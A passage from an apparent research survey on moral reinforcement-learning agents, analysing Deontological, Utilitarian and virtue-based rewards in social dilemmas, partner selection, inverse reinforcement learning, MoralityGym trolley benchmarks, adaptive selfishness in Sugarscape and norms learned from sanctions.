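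In the second phase, the Selfish agents already sought cooperators, but only to exploit them. Anastassacos and colleagues argue that the population therefore needed agents that retaliate as well as agents that choose partners well. Retaliating puts an agent at a disadvantage, because its last move is then a defection and others are less likely to choose it in the next episode. Agents that always cooperated earned the most at some stages, because retaliators protected them and they avoided this disadvantage.

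The result also depends on training conditions. With more exploration, the phases passed faster but the final population cooperated less. With too little exploration, the population did not reach cooperation even after twice as many episodes. In the 2024 study, eight Selfish agents in a population with eight agents of other types still mostly defected after 30,000 episodes, probably because the Utilitarian, Deontological and Virtue-kindness agents kept cooperating with defectors, so exploitation remained rewarding.

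*The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) formally analyzes how a selection rule changes a learner's rewards by changing which partners it is likely to meet. The paper notes that studies commonly find a rule helps if cooperators meet more often or stay together longer. It describes agents that learn "Out-for-Tat", leaving a partner after a defection, as protection against exploitation. The Deontological majority instead chooses defectors, so this line of work would predict the failure to promote cooperation.

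Populations of selfish learners can also escape mutual defection without choosing partners. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) reports that variation in learning rates can be enough. A population can therefore behave quite differently from a pair even when every agent is selfish, and such differences are not always due to partner selection or moral rewards.

*Why Are We Moral?* (2025) simulated language model agents and found that moral agents avoided selfish partners, unlike the Deontological agents, which sought them. The agents could see labels showing one another's moral type, and those prompted to value cooperative trust used the labels to exclude selfish agents. In one case study with scarce resources, both selfish agents died before reproducing. Hiding the labels delayed the selfish agents' elimination by about 30 steps. The moral agents' instructions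 gave them a reason to care who their partners were, which the Deontological reward does not provide.

### Where the fault lies

Tennant and colleagues conclude that narrowly defined norms can lead to self-sabotage and harm the whole population. The cause could also be norm-following in general, or the use of the moral reward to train partner selection. Their results count against norm-following in general, because populations with a Virtue-kindness majority cooperated as much as those with a Utilitarian majority. Virtue-kindness agents also follow a norm and use one reward for both networks, but they receive 5 for cooperating with anybody, so their reward gives them no reason to prefer defectors.

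New experiments could distinguish between the remaining explanations. The table gives the expected reward from one game under several designs, assuming that the agent follows its norm except when exploring and that its partner repeats its last move.

| Reward for choosing a partner | Past cooperator | Past defector | Expected preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original penalty | −0.125 | 0 | Defectors |
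| 5 for cooperating with a past cooperator | 4.875 | 0 | Cooperators |
| −5 for not copying the partner's last move | −0.125 | −0.125 | None |
| Game reward, with the original penalty for playing | 3.025 | 0.025 | Cooperators |
| Virtue-kindness reward | 4.875 | 4.875 | None |

Replacing the penalty with a bonus for cooperating with past cooperators would leave the norm almost unchanged, because within a game, cooperating with a past cooperator would still be worth 5 more than defecting. But the agent could now earn the bonus only with a past cooperator as its partner, so its partner preference should reverse. If it did, the original result would be due more to writing the norm as a penalty than to the norm's content. This prediction has some support, since the malicious Deontological agent receives a bonus under the same condition and learned to prefer past cooperators.

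Requiring the agent to copy its partner's last move would test whether the norm is too narrow. Choosing a past defector would no longer keep the agent from violating the norm, because cooperating with one would now be a violation. The agent would also defend itself against past defectors by defecting. This norm would remove the attraction to defectors without creating a preference for cooperators, so a designer who wants that preference has to include partner choice in the norm. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* cites an argument by Viktor Vanberg and Roger Congleton that leaving a partner who defects is the moral choice. In their tournaments, a strategy that did this outperformed Tit for Tat.

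The details of a norm matter in other population models too. In *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, agents have reputations, and a norm determines how others judge their conduct within and between two groups. Changing the norm can affect whether cooperation is fair, and fewer norms lead to fair cooperation when the agents are independent reinforcement learners.

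An experiment could test the effect of the shared reward by training the selection network on the game reward while the playing network keeps the Deontological penalty. The agent should then choose cooperators, as the Selfish agents of Anastassacos and colleagues did. This would be an easy fix, but the agent's morality would not guide its choice of partners. A better control would also include random pairing, as the 2019 study did, to measure how much cooperation the Deontological majority loses by choosing its partners.

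The preference for defectors seems to require both the penalty and the shared reward. The Virtue-kindness agent shares one reward between its networks without developing the preference, and a Deontological agent whose selection network used the game reward would have no incentive to develop it. Exploration probably matters too. If the agents stopped making random moves after training, they would no longer violate the norm by accident, and past cooperators would be as safe to choose as defectors. Any preference that remained would have to be left over from early training.

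Researchers could also test whether the agents avoid partners because of a bad last move or because they recognize particular individuals. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026) points out that an earlier selection design implicitly gave its networks information about identity. The 2024 design does too, because each agent keeps the same place in the list of last moves. A Deontological agent could therefore learn that the agent in a certain place habitually defects. Shuffling the list in every episode would remove that information and leave only the last moves.

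Ashlock, Smucker and colleagues, in *Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma*, let agents choose and refuse partners according to the payoffs they expected, and suggest that defectors in small populations risk isolation. Most later learning studies do not let agents refuse. In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023), for example, a chosen agent must play ten rounds with whoever chose it. Refusal would probably make matters worse for Deontological agents with the original penalty. Their expected reward for playing a past cooperator is −0.125, so if refusing earned 0, they would learn to refuse past cooperators and keep accepting defectors.

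## Testing which class an agent belongs to

Anyone who can read an agent's code can classify it by design, checking whether its moral reward or filter depends on payoffs or on conformity to a rule. An outside observer may have only a record of the agent's moves and must then classify it by behaviour. The two methods can disagree because an agent doesn't always learn the behaviour that its training rewarded. Some of the Virtue-equality agents in the 2023 study were still exploiting cooperators after 10,000 rounds, and an observer would have taken them for Selfish agents.

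### Different rewards, same conduct

The Utilitarian, Deontological and Virtue-kindness agents cooperated with one another in every run of the 2023 Prisoner's Dilemma. An observer who saw only their final moves could not have told them apart, even after more rounds of the same cooperation. This is a general problem for inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even with unlimited data.

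A proof in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) relies on the fact that, for any set of acceptable actions chosen for each state, some reward function makes exactly those actions optimal. An agent that always follows a rule in one environment could therefore be maximising a reward, and its behaviour there doesn't show what that reward depends on.

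Conditional cooperation looks like a better clue, since the Deontological norm refers to the partner's last move. But payoffs alone can produce it, as they do in inequity-averse agents. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, built an agent that cooperates conditionally without seeing its partner's moves at all. It has two policies, one trained on each player's own reward and one on the joint reward. It follows the cooperative policy while its own average reward is above a threshold, and the selfish policy otherwise:

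$$T = (1-\alpha)\,\rho_{CC} + \alpha\,\rho_{CD}$$

Here $\rho_{CC}$ is the agent's average reward when both players cooperate, $\rho_{CD}$ is its average reward when it cooperates and the other player defects, and α sets how lenient it is. In the 2023 Prisoner's Dilemma these averages are 3 and 1, so with α = 0.25 the threshold is 2.5. Suppose the agent cooperates in the first round. Against a constant cooperator its average stays at 3, so it keeps cooperating. Against a constant defector its average starts at 1 and never exceeds 2, so it defects from the second round on. Tit for Tat would make the same moves as this agent against either partner.

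To tell the two classes apart, an experimenter has to separate the partner's moves from their results. Peysakhovich and Lerer did this with a version of the video game Pong in which scoring earns 1 point and takes 2 from the other player, so cooperators try not to score. In a "risky" variant, the other player loses 2/*p* points with probability *p*. The expected loss is still 2, but if *p* is 0.1, a player has a 35% chance of losing nothing after its partner scores ten times. In short risky games, defectors exploited the agents that relied on past rewards but could not exploit agents that judged each of the partner's moves by its expected effect. A partner that has defected can also restore cooperation with the reward-based agent by giving it extra payoff.

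### The cost-insensitivity test

Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, tried to infer motives from behaviour by making good conduct harder or less rewarding. Their example is a person who volunteers at a charity to impress a date. If the date is sent elsewhere or the shifts get longer, this volunteer should quit sooner than one who cares about the work. Researchers use a similar method with animals, raising the number of responses needed for each reward (2, 4, 8, 16 and so on) until the animal gives up.

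Mao and colleagues set two criteria for concluding that one agent behaves more morally than another. The first agent must be less sensitive than the second to rising costs when the behaviour is morally relevant, and it must still adapt to costs when the behaviour is morally neutral. The second criterion rules out agents that ignore every cost.

The test environment is a grid world with a tall agent and a short one. The tall agent can pick fruit from trees and shrubs and digest all of it, but it cannot tell red fruit from yellow. The short agent can digest only yellow fruit. It cannot reach the trees, does not know which plants are too high for it, and succeeds in only 30% of its attempts to pick from shrubs. It can, however, show the tall agent what it needs by trying to pick it. The researchers counted one act of helping each time three things happened in order:

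1. The short agent tried to pick a yellow fruit and failed.
2. The tall agent picked that fruit and dropped it.
3. The short agent picked it up and ate it.

The researchers made helping harder by placing a desert between the red fruit and the yellow fruit. The tall agent can live on red fruit, and it cannot eat while crossing the desert to help.

The tall agent learned from its own reward minus β times Hughes and colleagues' "guilt" penalty for being ahead. The penalty is calculated from running totals that keep 97.5% of their value from one step to the next. Mao and colleagues trained three tall agents, A, B and C, with β set to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Their short partners learned only from their own rewards. During training, the size of the desert was either 0 or an odd number from 1 to 15. The agents had a memory network, so they could adapt to a new desert after training. The test used even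 sizes from 0 to 20, of which only 0 had appeared in training.

Agent A consistently helped more than Agent B as the desert grew, and Agent C stopped helping once helping required a sacrifice. The paper plots the number of helping events per episode but gives no counts in the text. It describes only one tall agent for each value of β, so chance differences between training runs could have contributed to the ordering.

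### What persistence shows about motive

Mao and colleagues say they cannot yet conclude anything about the agents' moral cognition, because they tested only the first criterion. Agent A may simply be inflexible. Removing the short agent would make all the tall agent's conduct morally neutral, but they think it unlikely that their agents would then behave differently.

Even with that control, the size of the incentive could still explain the agents' behavior. While the tall agent is ahead, each point that the short agent earns reduces the penalty by β immediately and by slightly less on each later step. If the tall agent stays ahead, the total reduction approaches 40β, ignoring discounting, which is 30 points for Agent A, 20 for B and 10 for C. Agent A is also the most willing to cross the desert, followed by B and then C. A Selfish agent that received 30 points from the environment for each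 act of helping should be as persistent as Agent A.

The penalty also makes it hard to tell how much an agent sacrifices by going without fruit. When a tall agent eats a fruit while well ahead, it adds to its own penalty for many steps, and at all three values of β the added penalty can outweigh the reward from the fruit. If the code follows the published formula, an agent with a large lead may sacrifice nothing by going without fruit in the desert.

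All three agents are consequentialist, so the experiment compares the strength of a motive within one class. Using the same test to compare classes would be unfair to a Utilitarian agent. If the tall agent loses three fruits by helping and the short agent gains only one, a Utilitarian should stop helping, and it would then do worse on the first criterion. An agent whose filter required helping would keep helping at any distance.

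A better test would vary the benefit to the short agent as well as the cost to the tall one. The cost at which the Utilitarian stops helping should rise with the benefit, while the filtered agent should ignore both cost and benefit. Research on people draws a similar distinction. *Prosocial decisions in naturalistic helping scenarios are predicted by cost-benefit tradeoffs* found that people more sensitive to punishment gave more weight to the cost of helping, while more agreeable or empathetic people were generally more disposed to help, whatever the costs and benefits.

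### Three probes in a matrix game

Observing an agent in several environments narrows down its possible rewards. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites a result that, under certain conditions, behaviour observed under different environment dynamics identifies the reward up to a constant. In the paper's own method, the observer chooses the environments. To tell moral classes apart, the useful environments are those where agents from different classes should act differently.

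The agent also has to be able to respond to the change. A Q-learning agent stores value estimates but not the payoffs that produced them. If its training has stopped, a new payoff table does not change its behavior, and a Utilitarian agent keeps cooperating as if it were following a rule. Something similar may happen in people. *Model-free* learning, which includes Q-learning, repeats what has worked before without predicting outcomes. In an exploratory analysis, *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others* found that people who more strongly rejected harming one person to help several also relied more on model-free learning when avoiding harm to others. The correlation was moderate (0.37), with a wide 95% confidence interval (0.05 to 0.62).

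The three probes below are illustrations devised for this report. Their predictions are calculated from the reward formulas of Tennant and colleagues and are not experimental results. The partner is a script that cooperates in every round, so defecting always breaks the Deontological norm and never provokes retaliation. Each agent learns only from its own type's reward and trains from scratch under each set of payoffs until its estimates settle. Payoffs go to the agent, the partner and, in the third probe, a bystander.

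| Setting | Agent cooperates | Agent defects | Selfish | Utilitarian | Deontological |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 3, 3 | 4, 1 | D | C | C |
| Probe 1a: lower temptation | 3, 3 | 2, 1 | C | C | C |
| Probe 1b: higher temptation | 3, 3 | 10, 1 | D | D | C |
| Probe 2: violation benefits both | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | D | D | C |
| Probe 3: obedience harms a bystander | 3, 3, −3 | 4, 1, 0 | D | D if its reward includes the bystander, otherwise C | C |

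The first probe changes the agent's own payoff for defecting without changing the rule. Lowering that payoff to 2 makes the Selfish agent cooperate, so all three types behave the same way. Raising it to 10 makes the Utilitarian defect, because exploitation then gives the higher joint payoff.

The second probe changes only the partner's payoff when the agent defects, from 1 to 4. The Selfish agent's incentives are the same as in the original game, but the joint payoff for defecting rises from 5 to 8, so the Utilitarian switches to defecting. This switch is better evidence of a Utilitarian reward than the one in probe 1b. An agent that subtracted a norm penalty of 5 from its game reward would also switch in probe 1b, because the temptation outweighs the penalty. In the second probe, that agent would earn −1 by defecting, so it would cooperate.

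In the third probe, cooperating obeys the norm but takes 3 points from a bystander. The published Utilitarian formula adds up only the two players' payoffs, which total 6 for cooperating and 5 for defecting, so an agent using it would cooperate. If the formula included the bystander, the totals would be 3 and 5, and the agent would defect. An agent that cooperates in this probe could therefore be following a norm or maximizing a reward that omits the bystander's payoff.

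The Deontological agent cooperates in every row, but so would a faulty agent that could not learn anything else. Mao and colleagues' second criterion would rule out the faulty agent, but it would also rule out the 2023 Deontological agent. That agent's own reward does not include the game reward, so payoffs do not affect its choice even when its norm allows either move. A lexicographic agent, which uses the game reward to break moral ties, would pass. When paired with a script that always defects, it would choose whichever move had the higher payoff, and an experimenter could check this by changing the payoffs.

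No single row separates all three types, so a test needs several settings. Tests of language model agents also need several settings, because the agents' moral conduct in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* varied with the game, the moral framing and the risk to their survival.

### MoralityGym and ordered norms

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) offers a larger set of 98 test cases based on the trolley problem. They use 11 grid-world layouts with different numbers of humans, animals and robots in danger. The agent earns 100 points for reaching a goal and loses 100 if it is harmed. On the way it can pull levers to divert trolleys and, in some layouts, push a character onto the track. The benchmark scores moral conduct separately from task performance.

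Each norm has a label for the relevant conduct or outcome, a measure of how far a policy shows it, a rank called its force, and a marker for whether the norm prescribes or prohibits. A policy receives a score $M_i$ between 0 and 1 for each norm. A *morality chain* puts the norms in order, and the overall score is a weighted average:

$$\mathcal{M} = \frac{\sum_i w_i M_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_k = 1, \qquad w_{i-1} = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(1+\sum_{j=i}^{k} w_j\right)$$

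The lowest norm, number $k$, has a weight of 1. The constant β is the smallest difference in a norm's score that should count, for example 0.01. An improvement of that size on a higher norm outweighs anything the agent could gain on all the lower ones. With two norms and β = 0.01, the weights are 200 and 1.

In one problem, a trolley will kill five people unless the agent acts. It can flip a switch, which kills three, or push one person onto the track, which kills only that person. The formula gives these scores under two opposite orderings of the same norms:

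| Choice | Deaths | "No personal harm" ranked first | "Minimise harm" ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Flip the switch | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the person | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

The best choice shows which norm ranks first, so the problem works like the third probe. But the lower-ranked norm barely affects the overall score. When "no personal harm" ranks first, doing nothing scores only 0.002 less than flipping the switch, although two more people die.

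Rosen and colleagues used four chains. The Utility chain minimises harm to humans, then animals, then robots. The Dual-Process chain adds a norm against personally harming each group and ranks it just above the norm of minimising harm to that group. The other two chains are versions of these with an added norm of self-preservation.

The experiments tested a random policy and four deep reinforcement learning methods. PPO, a standard algorithm, learned only from the task reward. Shaped PPO subtracted a weighted moral cost from that reward. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO are "safe" learning methods, designed to maximise the task reward while keeping the moral cost within a limit, here zero. The table gives unweighted averages of the published scenario scores, which come from three training runs.

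| Chain | Random | PPO | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | Shaped PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Utility with self-preservation | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Dual-Process | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Dual-Process with self-preservation | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 0.98 |

Shaped PPO scored highest in all 14 combinations of chain and scenario. It had an advantage because its moral cost uses the same norm weights as the final score. The result is consistent with the earlier point that a large enough penalty can reproduce a strict ordering in a fixed environment, but it does not show that the agent would keep to that ordering if the task reward grew.

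The random policy beat PPO in 12 of the 14 combinations and PPO-Lagrangian in 13. PPO has no reason to pull a lever on the way to its goal, while a random policy sometimes pulls one by accident. In one scenario with self-preservation, the random policy scored 0.955, higher than CPO's 0.849, probably because it rarely pushed anyone and the norm against pushing has most of the weight in the score. An agent can therefore score high by doing very little. The scores for individual norms are more informative. Shaped PPO and CPO protected humans almost perfectly but protected themselves badly, while PPO did the reverse.

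Only one agent learns in MoralityGym. The humans, animals and other robots do not act on their own, and the trolleys follow their tracks. The benchmark can test a norm against pushing people, but it cannot test conditional cooperation or show whether a partner would learn to exploit the agent's norm. Rosen and colleagues also note that a strict ordering of norms cannot represent dilemmas in which two conflicting norms are equally strong.

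### When training was too narrow

Suppose a Utilitarian agent and a Deontological agent have both trained only with a partner that always cooperates. Neither has seen its partner defect, so their estimates for both moves after a defection are still at the starting value of zero. If an experimenter stops their training and pairs them with a defector, their first moves will depend on how the program breaks ties. The experimenter might conclude that both agents belong to the same class.

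Deep learning agents do not have this exact problem, because a neural network always extends what it has learned to new states. The observer then has to work out whether the agent's response reflects its reward or an accident of generalisation. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that the observer's inferences may also fail to carry over to new environments. A reward function inferred in one environment may correctly predict the best policy there, but it is not guaranteed to do so if the discount factor changes or actions lead to different states. The prediction remains reliable if only the starting state changes.

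Mao and colleagues made the test conditions less unfamiliar by training agents with many desert sizes and testing them on sizes in between. Their largest test deserts, sizes 16 to 20, were still larger than any used in training. If an agent stops helping there, it may be because helping requires a greater sacrifice or because the agent is failing in an unfamiliar situation, so they recommend checking whether its overall performance has collapsed.

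Using the three probes without retraining the agent would require the same care. The agent would have to observe the payoffs and have trained on games in which they varied. Otherwise, an agent that had trained only with a temptation payoff of 4 and still cooperated at 10 might be following a norm, or it might never have learned that payoffs can change.

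## Fixed and changing moral dispositions

A test of an agent's moral class helps predict its later conduct only if its moral disposition stays the same. The agents in the earlier experiments had fixed moral rewards, but some researchers want moral dispositions to change with an agent's circumstances or with the society around it. They use "dynamic" for several arrangements, and an argument for one may not support the others.

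### Four things that can change

| | What changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned behaviour | The agent's policy | Its moral reward |
| Adjustable parameters | A number in the agent's moral calculation, such as the weight on its own interests | The rule for adjusting that number |
| Changing norms | What the society around the agent approves of | The way the agent learns or receives the norm |
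| Changing populations | The share of each type of agent | Each individual's disposition |

All the moral learners described so far change their behaviour as they learn. A Utilitarian agent, for example, may change its policy for thousands of rounds while its reward formula stays the same. The argument for this design is that a designer rarely knows how the agent's partners will act, so the agent has to find out by trial which conduct earns the most moral reward.

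The case for adjustable parameters is that the right amount of self-sacrifice depends on the situation. *Dynamic Greed in Artificial Moral Agents* (Kremer-Herman and Jiang, 2025) gives the example of Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables*, who steals bread for his starving family. Most people would excuse him, as they excuse someone who breaks traffic laws in a medical emergency. Another reason is that, in the two-player experiments, a Selfish partner can exploit a Utilitarian agent indefinitely if the agent never gives its own payoff more weight.

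Norms also change over time and differ between places. A self-driving car that follows one city's driving customs may be a nuisance in another, and a machine that runs for decades may still be following its designers' moral consensus after people have abandoned it.

The mix of agents in a population can change even if no individual agent does. If one type earns more reward than another, and people copy or buy the successful type, its share grows. Designers need to anticipate this process, although they don't choose it the way they choose a reward. A disposition that works well in today's population may, as it spreads, remove the conditions it depends on.

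### Selfishness that follows survival prospects

Kremer-Herman and Jiang tested adjustable parameters in Sugarscape, a simulated society in which agents move around a grid, gather sugar and spice, and die if they run out of either. The agents can also trade, lend, reproduce, fight and catch diseases. Each agent scores a possible action $a$ by how happy it would make everyone it affects:

$$U(a) = s\,h_{\text{self}}(a) + (1-s)\sum_{j} h_j(a)$$

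Here $h_{\text{self}}$ is the agent's own happiness from the action, the sum covers the other agents, and $s$ is the agent's selfishness. An egoist has $s = 1$, an altruist has $s = 0$, and a utilitarian has $s = 0.5$, which gives everyone equal weight. The agent is consequentialist at every value of $s$.

Suppose an action would give the agent 2 units of happiness and take 1.5 from each of two neighbours. Doing nothing has a utility of 0. At $s = 0.5$ the action's utility is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the agent does nothing. At $s = 0.7$ it is 1.4 − 0.9 = 0.5, so the agent acts. The two options have equal utility at $s = 0.6$, and the agent acts at any higher value of $s$.

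In the dynamic version, an agent checks at the end of each turn how many steps it could survive on its current supplies. If that number has dropped since the last turn, $s$ rises by 0.01; otherwise, $s$ falls by 0.01. The utilitarian in the example would therefore take the harmful action after 11 drops in a row.

These agents calculate the utility of each action from the formula. They are not reinforcement learners, because they have no policy to train and no return to maximise. An agent makes the 0.01 adjustment automatically, whether or not earlier adjustments helped.

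The researchers generated 200 starting set-ups with 250 agents each and ran six versions of every one for 5,000 steps. Agents live for at most 100 steps, so a surviving society passes through at least 50 generations.

| Society | Extinct | Survived without growing | Grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist, fixed | 83 | 10 | 107 |
| Altruist, dynamic | 61 | 1 | 138 |
| Utilitarian, fixed | 0 | 0 | 200 |
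| Utilitarian, dynamic | 13 | 0 | 187 |
| Egoist, fixed | 89 | 1 | 110 |
| Egoist, dynamic | 26 | 1 | 173 |

Adjustment helped the two extreme types and harmed the utilitarians. The fixed utilitarian societies did best on every measure. None died out, and they reached the largest average population, nearly 1,200.

Most of the danger comes at the start, when random placement leaves some agents in barren areas and many starve or die in fights. Despite this danger, the rule makes the few survivors less selfish, because they gather plenty of resources and their prospects improve. Kremer-Herman and Jiang attribute both the extinctions among dynamic utilitarians and the survival of many egoist societies to this drop in selfishness.

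A simpler explanation that fits all three comparisons is that societies do better when selfishness is closer to 0.5. The rule moved egoists and altruists towards that value and utilitarians away from it. To find out whether adapting itself helps, the researchers would need to compare each dynamic society with one whose selfishness is fixed at the level the dynamic society reached.

Those levels are also less certain than they look, because the paper's averages count every extinct society as zero. The paper gives a long-run average selfishness of about 52% for dynamic egoists and 25% for dynamic altruists. If all 200 societies have equal weight, the averages among survivors are about 60% and 36%. Counting extinct societies as zero also affects the paper's main results, in which dynamic egoist societies had twice the population of fixed ones, 1.7 times the survival prospects and 1.6 times the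 happiness. Since 174 dynamic egoist societies survived and only 111 fixed ones did, the difference in survival alone would give a happiness ratio of 1.57. Agents in surviving dynamic societies may therefore have been hardly any happier than those in surviving fixed ones.

A rule like this could still be useful to an agent in a social dilemma. Suppose an agent in the 2023 Prisoner's Dilemma weights its own payoff by $s$ and its partner's by $1-s$. Cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1 point and raises its partner's by 2, whatever the partner does, so the agent cooperates as long as $s$ is below 2/3. Suppose it needs 2 points per round to live on, starts at $s = 0.5$ and has a partner that always defects. It gets only 1 point per round, so its reserves shrink, and after 17 rounds $s$ reaches 0.67 and it defects. Mutual defection gives it the 2 points it needs, so $s$ drops to 0.66 and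 it cooperates again. From then on it alternates between defecting and cooperating, and averages 1.5 points per round instead of 1. This gives the agent some protection without a rule about defectors, but it also lets anyone who controls the agent's income influence its morals.

### Learning a norm from public sanctions

With the norm-based rewards, shields and supervisors described earlier, somebody has to write the norm down. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, built agents that infer a norm from the punishments around them. An agent punishes another by hitting it with a beam, which freezes the target for 25 steps and marks it. A second hit on a marked agent costs it 10 points and removes it from the game for another 25 steps. Learning works as follows:

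1. Whenever one agent has another within range, a public record stores what the first agent saw and whether it fired. Firing counts as disapproval, and holding fire counts as approval.
2. Each agent uses the record to train its own classifier, a neural network that estimates how likely the group is to punish what the agent sees.
3. If the agent fires when that estimate is at least 50%, it receives a bonus. If it fires when the estimate is lower, it receives a penalty, which was twice the bonus in the main experiments. Holding fire earns nothing in either case.

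These agents are norm-following when they punish others, because the bonus depends on whether a punishment matches the group's pattern, not on its effects. But they receive no moral reward for obeying the norm themselves. Like a Selfish agent, they obey it to the extent that other agents' beams reduce the reward from disobeying.

One of the test games, Allelopathic Harvest, has 16 players and berries in three colours. Each colour grows faster the more of it there is, so the group does best if everyone plants the same one. Half the players get twice as much reward from red berries as from other colours, and the other half get twice as much from green. Every player would also rather eat than plant. An agent takes on the colour of the berry it last planted and may turn grey when it eats, which helps other players recognise free riders.

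Across 20 runs, the most common colour made up more than half the berries on average. The agents also earned more reward than learners without a classifier, even after subtracting what they lost when punished. They fired about as often as the other learners, so the improvement came from their choice of whom to punish. The agents showed similar benefits over ten runs of a version of Cleanup in which the players must agree which of two kinds of pollution to remove.

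The classifier creates a bandwagon effect. If agents happen to punish one kind of conduct slightly more often early in training, their classifiers learn the pattern, the bonus encourages more of that punishment, and it becomes a norm. The norm is not always good; some groups settled on blue berries, which no player preferred. Vinitsky and colleagues accept that in some games their agents might learn only harmful or unfair norms. They see this as realistic and useful for studying human societies, but it is a risk for anyone designing moral machines.

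The agents also needed a fixed component. The researchers stopped training the classifiers after 50 million steps. When they let the training continue past that point in the Cleanup game, the group's return rose sharply and then decayed. They could not establish why, but suggested two possible causes. Agents that are still exploring sometimes punish cooperators by accident, and a classifier that keeps training may learn to mark cooperators for punishment. Alternatively, once punishment has eliminated a kind of bad conduct, the classifier gets no new examples of it and may stop classifying it as something the group disapproves of, so the conduct returns.

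Freezing the classifier solved the problem but made the agents somewhat less adaptable. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that cars could learn local driving customs from a database of sanctions. A car with a frozen classifier could learn the customs of the city where it trained, but if the customs later changed, it would still have an incentive to enforce the old ones.

### Learners whose reward changes

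An agent can also receive a new reward instead of inferring a new norm. *Learning behaviours*, a chapter of Chaput's doctoral thesis, describes a simulated neighbourhood in which households, offices and a school share a limited supply of electricity. Each building has a learning agent that observes 11 quantities, such as the hour and its battery level, and sets six others, such as how much energy to take from the grid.

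These quantities vary continuously, so an ordinary Q-table would need infinitely many entries. Chaput instead uses a self-organising map, a grid of units that gradually spread out to cover the situations the agent meets. The agent treats each situation as an example of the nearest unit. With 144 units for situations and nine for actions, its estimates fit in a table of 1,296 numbers. This method is called Q-SOM. A variant, Q-DSOM, uses a map designed to reorganise itself after sudden changes.

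These agents never reduce their exploration or learning rates, so they can relearn when rewards change, but some of their behaviour always remains random. The agents in the 2023 dilemma experiments did reduce these rates, and would have been slow to respond to a change of reward near the end of a run.

Chaput changed the reward during the run to imitate a change in society's values. For the first 2,000 steps, an agent earned reward for limiting the group's over-consumption. After that, the reward was the average of its scores for over-consumption and equality of comfort between buildings. In a harder version, the agent's own comfort became a third component after 6,000 steps. The table shows average scores over ten runs with 26 agents. DDPG is a standard deep learning method for continuous actions, and MADDPG is a version for several agents that pools their data during training.

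| Reward | Q-SOM | Q-DSOM | DDPG | MADDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-consumption only, fixed | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| Changes once | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Changes twice | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

Q-SOM and DDPG did almost equally well when the reward stayed fixed, and Q-SOM was clearly ahead when the reward changed. This suggests that Q-SOM adapts better, but the evidence is indirect because each score is an average over the whole run and does not show how quickly the agents recovered from a change. The first change may also have been easy to adapt to. As Chaput points out, an agent can satisfy the over-consumption reward by using no energy, and if every agent did so, the buildings would also be equally uncomfortable. A real conflict arises only when the reward starts to include the agents' own comfort.

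All of Chaput's rewards depend on outcomes, so his agents remain consequentialist even when the rewarded outcomes change. The experimenter changed the reward formula on a schedule, and the agents adapted to it without detecting any shift in people's moral views. They would have adapted to a morally worse formula in the same way.

Jakob Stenseke's *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons* (2022) models a virtue as a disposition to act in a certain way, which the agent strengthens or weakens through experience. The designer fixes which virtues the agent can have and what counts as *eudaimonia* (the Greek term for a flourishing life), which supplies the reward. Because the agent's standard of a good life stays fixed while its character develops, this is closer to learning under a fixed moral reward than the word "character" suggests.

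### Moral change or noise

An agent that takes its values from people has to decide which changes in their judgments to follow. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (November 2025), researchers asked over 400 participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the questions in later sessions. On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated question roughly 6–20% of the time.

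Much of this could happen without anyone changing their mind. Suppose a person has a settled view but gives the wrong answer with probability $e$ because of haste or inattention. Two answers to the same question then differ with probability $2e(1-e)$. An error rate of 3% produces about 6% disagreement, and a rate of 11% produces about 20%. An agent that updated its values after every reversal would be treating these errors as changes of mind.

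The study found that models trained on people's answers became less accurate over time, and that the pattern of reasoning fitted to some participants shifted significantly. Random slips would not make a person's early answers predict later sessions less accurately than nearby ones, so something more systematic than carelessness probably caused the shifts in those participants.

Even a systematic shift is not necessarily a moral improvement. A participant who starts to ignore a patient's number of dependants may have concluded that it is irrelevant, or may be tired and simplifying the task. The data would look the same in both cases, but an agent should follow only the first kind of change. A designer could ask participants for their reasons, or check whether they still endorse the new answer when shown the old one. But the designer would then be setting a fixed moral standard for which kinds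 of change are legitimate.

The problem is worse for agents that learn from sanctions, because a record of punishments contains even less information about reasons. A driver may honk at another car because it broke a rule or because of a bad mood.

### How moral AI could change a population

*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) models a human population in which each person's type is fixed but the mix of types changes. Selfish people care only about their own payoffs, while conditional cooperators get an extra benefit $b$ when both sides cooperate. Random pairs play a single Prisoner's Dilemma without seeing each other's preferences.

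Each person picks an AI agent to play for them. A "moral AI" can only cooperate, which makes it norm-following in the strictest sense, since a rule limits its set of actions. An unconstrained AI can cooperate or defect. Each side sees which AI the other has chosen before they act.

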